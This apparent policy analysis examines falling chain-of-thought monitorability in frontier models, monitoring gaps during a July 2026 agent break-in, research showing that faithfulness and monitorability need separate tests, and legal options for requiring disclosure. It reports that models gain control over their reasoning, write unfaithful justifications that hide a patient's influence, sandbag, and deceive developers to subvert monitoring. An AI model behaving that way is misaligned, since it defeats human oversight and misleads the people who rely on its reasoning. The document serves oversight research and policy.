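Outsiders cannot yet tell why monitorability fell. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes a report by The Information that a new performance technique may have made Astra's reasoning less transparent. OpenAI disputes this. It is "quite confident" that changes in architecture do not explain the increase in controllability, and fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning during training. An independent evaluator with access to the architecture could check the claim about architecture, which is a good argument for including architecture in the disclosures. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects monitoring to keep getting harder.

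### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The other two companies report smaller or less certain changes. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic found "slightly increased" controllability in Claude Mythos 5.1 compared with an earlier Mythos model, using the most effective prompt. Anthropic's own automated audits consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, but less in its more powerful models, so by this measure greater capability does not always make reasoning less faithful.

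Google DeepMind calls Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its past models, but describes its reasoning as legible and informative. It also found that Argon has no more control over its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro for texts of the same length. That comparison offers limited reassurance, because Cheng argues that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control than any current model, and that nobody noticed at its release because the test did not exist yet.

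The three companies' results cannot show whose models are easiest to monitor, because the companies use different tests, definitions and monitors, and can choose favourable comparisons. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, complains that Google's safety report compares Argon with one older model on some measures and a different one on others, so that Argon always comes out ahead.

### Whether the monitor is running

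Readable reasoning is useful only if a monitor checks it. During the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, OpenAI's monitor was not running. OpenAI had previously monitored its employees' use of its coding agent and many of its training runs. It now monitors all internal work in which Astra uses tools, including evaluations and training, and alerts staff who can stop a task. It has added similar monitoring for customers' use of Astra with tools, which it says takes significant computing power.

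None of the five indicators would have revealed the monitoring gap in July. Davies and Bearman exclude monitoring coverage from their study, although they consider the break-in arguably the most significant publicly acknowledged case of unsanctioned activity by AI agents. A model could score well on all five indicators while its developer left the riskiest work unmonitored. Developers should also disclose what share of agent activity their monitors cover and which kinds they leave out. This would need no new science, and an embedded evaluator could check the disclosure against the company's computing records.

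More coverage also means more reliance on AI monitors. Axios reported that one researcher who analysed the break-in said agents generate too much activity for people to monitor without AI. When AI does the monitoring, the quality of the monitor matters as much as the readability of the text.

### Why faithful reasoning and successful monitoring need separate tests

Davies and Bearman treat faithfulness as a precondition for effective monitoring. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that neither faithfulness nor monitorability establishes the other. An accurate account of a model's reasoning may be too technical for the monitor to judge, and a monitor may succeed because the final answer reveals the behaviour, whatever the reasoning contains.

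The researchers illustrate the first possibility with models that looked for security flaws in computer code. When they removed a component of one model's internal activity linked to identifying flaws, its verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random components. This suggests that the component influenced the answer. Yet a jury of three language models, given the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, could not reliably judge the written analyses. It graded 42 per cent of this model's analyses correctly, while always choosing the most common grade would have been right 53 per cent of the time. Across three models, it marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

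In the second study, some questions came with a hint attributed to an authority. In a small set of cases, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed, but a simple rule that used only the final answers did equally well. Seven analyses of the model's internal activity failed to trace the effect to any compact part of the network, so it remained unknown whether the reasoning was faithful.

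These experiments provide modest evidence, since the difference in changed verdicts was borderline statistically significant and judging a technical analysis differs from spotting bad intent. But the distinction between faithfulness and effective monitoring does not depend on them. It matters for any legal duty because a regulator that accepted a good faithfulness score as proof of effective monitoring could approve a model whose monitor misses most misconduct.

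Li and colleagues propose that each claim specify the property in question, what the evaluator could see, and which links in the argument rest on evidence and which on assumption. The evaluator might see internal activity, raw reasoning, a summary, or an explanation written for users. Summaries can omit the hesitation and self-correction in the raw reasoning, so testing a summary may reveal little about the reasoning itself.

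### Policy options

In 2025 Delaney, Guest and Araujo of IAPS set out options for preserving monitorability, and researchers have since proposed others. The main options are to require disclosure, give outsiders access, set a minimum level of monitorability, or restrict architectures.

Disclosure burdens developers least, because they already publish system cards and run many of the tests. It could also help companies coordinate, since a company may hesitate to sacrifice performance for readable reasoning if it cannot see whether its competitors do the same. But a company can report a decline and still release the model, as OpenAI did.

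Publishing any score also gives companies a reason to optimise the score instead of what it measures. Davies and Bearman try to limit this by specifying what information to report but not which test to use. That makes any one test harder to game, but each company can choose a test that suits it, and the results are difficult to compare. A better compromise might be for an outside body to run one common test on every model, with secret questions, while companies continue their own tests. AISI's tests of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol show that an outside body can produce comparable figures.

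There is no accepted common test for chain-of-thought monitorability yet. *Beyond Training* includes it among twenty ways to govern AI models in use. A second rater reassessed seven of the twenty and disagreed with the first rater on two. One of these was monitorability, which the second rater thought was further from ready than the first did.

Third-party access makes misleading scores easier to detect, but it exposes trade secrets. Competitors could use raw reasoning to train their own models, and that reasoning sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Anthropic says it would generally seek to share architecture details with evaluators where they are highly relevant, but warns of a high risk of leaks. Limiting access to vetted outsiders answers much of these objections. Embedded evaluators could work on the company's computers and would have more time than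 Apollo's three days. However, a company that can choose or dismiss its evaluators has considerable influence over them, so a law should either protect them from dismissal or let someone else appoint them.

Publishing all of a model's reasoning would be a mistake. Korbak and colleagues warn that developers might then train the reasoning to look harmless, to avoid legal trouble or embarrassment, which could make it useless for monitoring. They make no recommendation on whether to show it to users.

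Requiring a minimum level of monitorability would constrain developers more than requiring disclosure. OpenAI says that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate good behaviour, but it has not said what the limit is. A regulator would struggle to set one because nobody knows what score is safe enough, and a pass mark would give developers more reason to game the test. A fixed minimum could also block improvements. Korbak and colleagues think that some training on the reasoning itself might make models safer, even if it made them somewhat harder to monitor.

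A rule that compares each new model with its predecessor seems more workable for now. If the new model is clearly harder to monitor, the developer would have to show before release which other safeguards make up for the loss. According to Davies and Bearman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind have proposed something similar for models that move away from written reasoning.

Limits on architecture would address latent reasoning before a company has invested in it. Researchers have proposed measuring "opaque serial depth", the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps. This depends on the model's design, so a developer could not improve the figure by changing only the model's behavior. But written reasoning can slow a model down, so limits could be expensive, and they would have less effect on losses of readability that have other causes. If OpenAI is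 right that architecture does not explain Astra's increased controllability, a limit would not have prevented it. For now, the best case is for mandatory disclosure checked by outsiders, with the comparative rule as the next step.

### Laws that could include such a duty

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places stricter duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The larger developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and of the role of outside evaluators. The law does not mention chains of thought, but the five indicators would fit well in that summary.

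SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A gradual decline in the readability of a model's reasoning would not qualify, although it would make such incidents harder to notice. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar rules on published frameworks and incident reports, so legislators there could add the same indicators.

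The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer to a duty on reasoning. For models with systemic risk, it asks signatories to give independent evaluators access to chains of thought, where these exist, as part of monitoring after release. It also lists transparency into reasoning among emerging safety measures. The code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Separately from the code's voluntary status, the Commission can demand information from providers and test models itself. The code does not require developers to keep reasoning readable, so evaluators would lose this access if a model stopped writing out its reasoning.

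### Whether some domains need a stricter duty

Readable reasoning is more useful for monitoring some tasks than others. OpenAI finds that many highly destructive actions are obvious without it. It helps more when misconduct looks like an honest mistake, for example if a model deliberately does poor work in safety research or deliberately underperforms in a test of dangerous abilities. The requirement should therefore be strictest for those two uses, and for agents that do cybersecurity work with little supervision. What the model is doing would define the domain, so the same model could face different requirements in different jobs.

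On one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning often gave a justification that seemed independent of that opinion. A doctor who read it could wrongly conclude that only the medical evidence had affected the answer. Such reasoning could also appear to meet the FDA's condition that doctors can review the basis for a recommendation. For medical chatbots, hint tests that use patients' opinions and other irrelevant details would be more useful than a readability score.

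In biology, a requirement for readable reasoning can apply only to language models. A protein model such as ESM3 writes no reasoning, so its host has to rely on logs and user checks. When a language model agent uses such a tool, its reasoning may show why it requested a particular design, which the tool's log would not. If the agent runs on an open-weight model on the user's own computer, only the user can see that reasoning.
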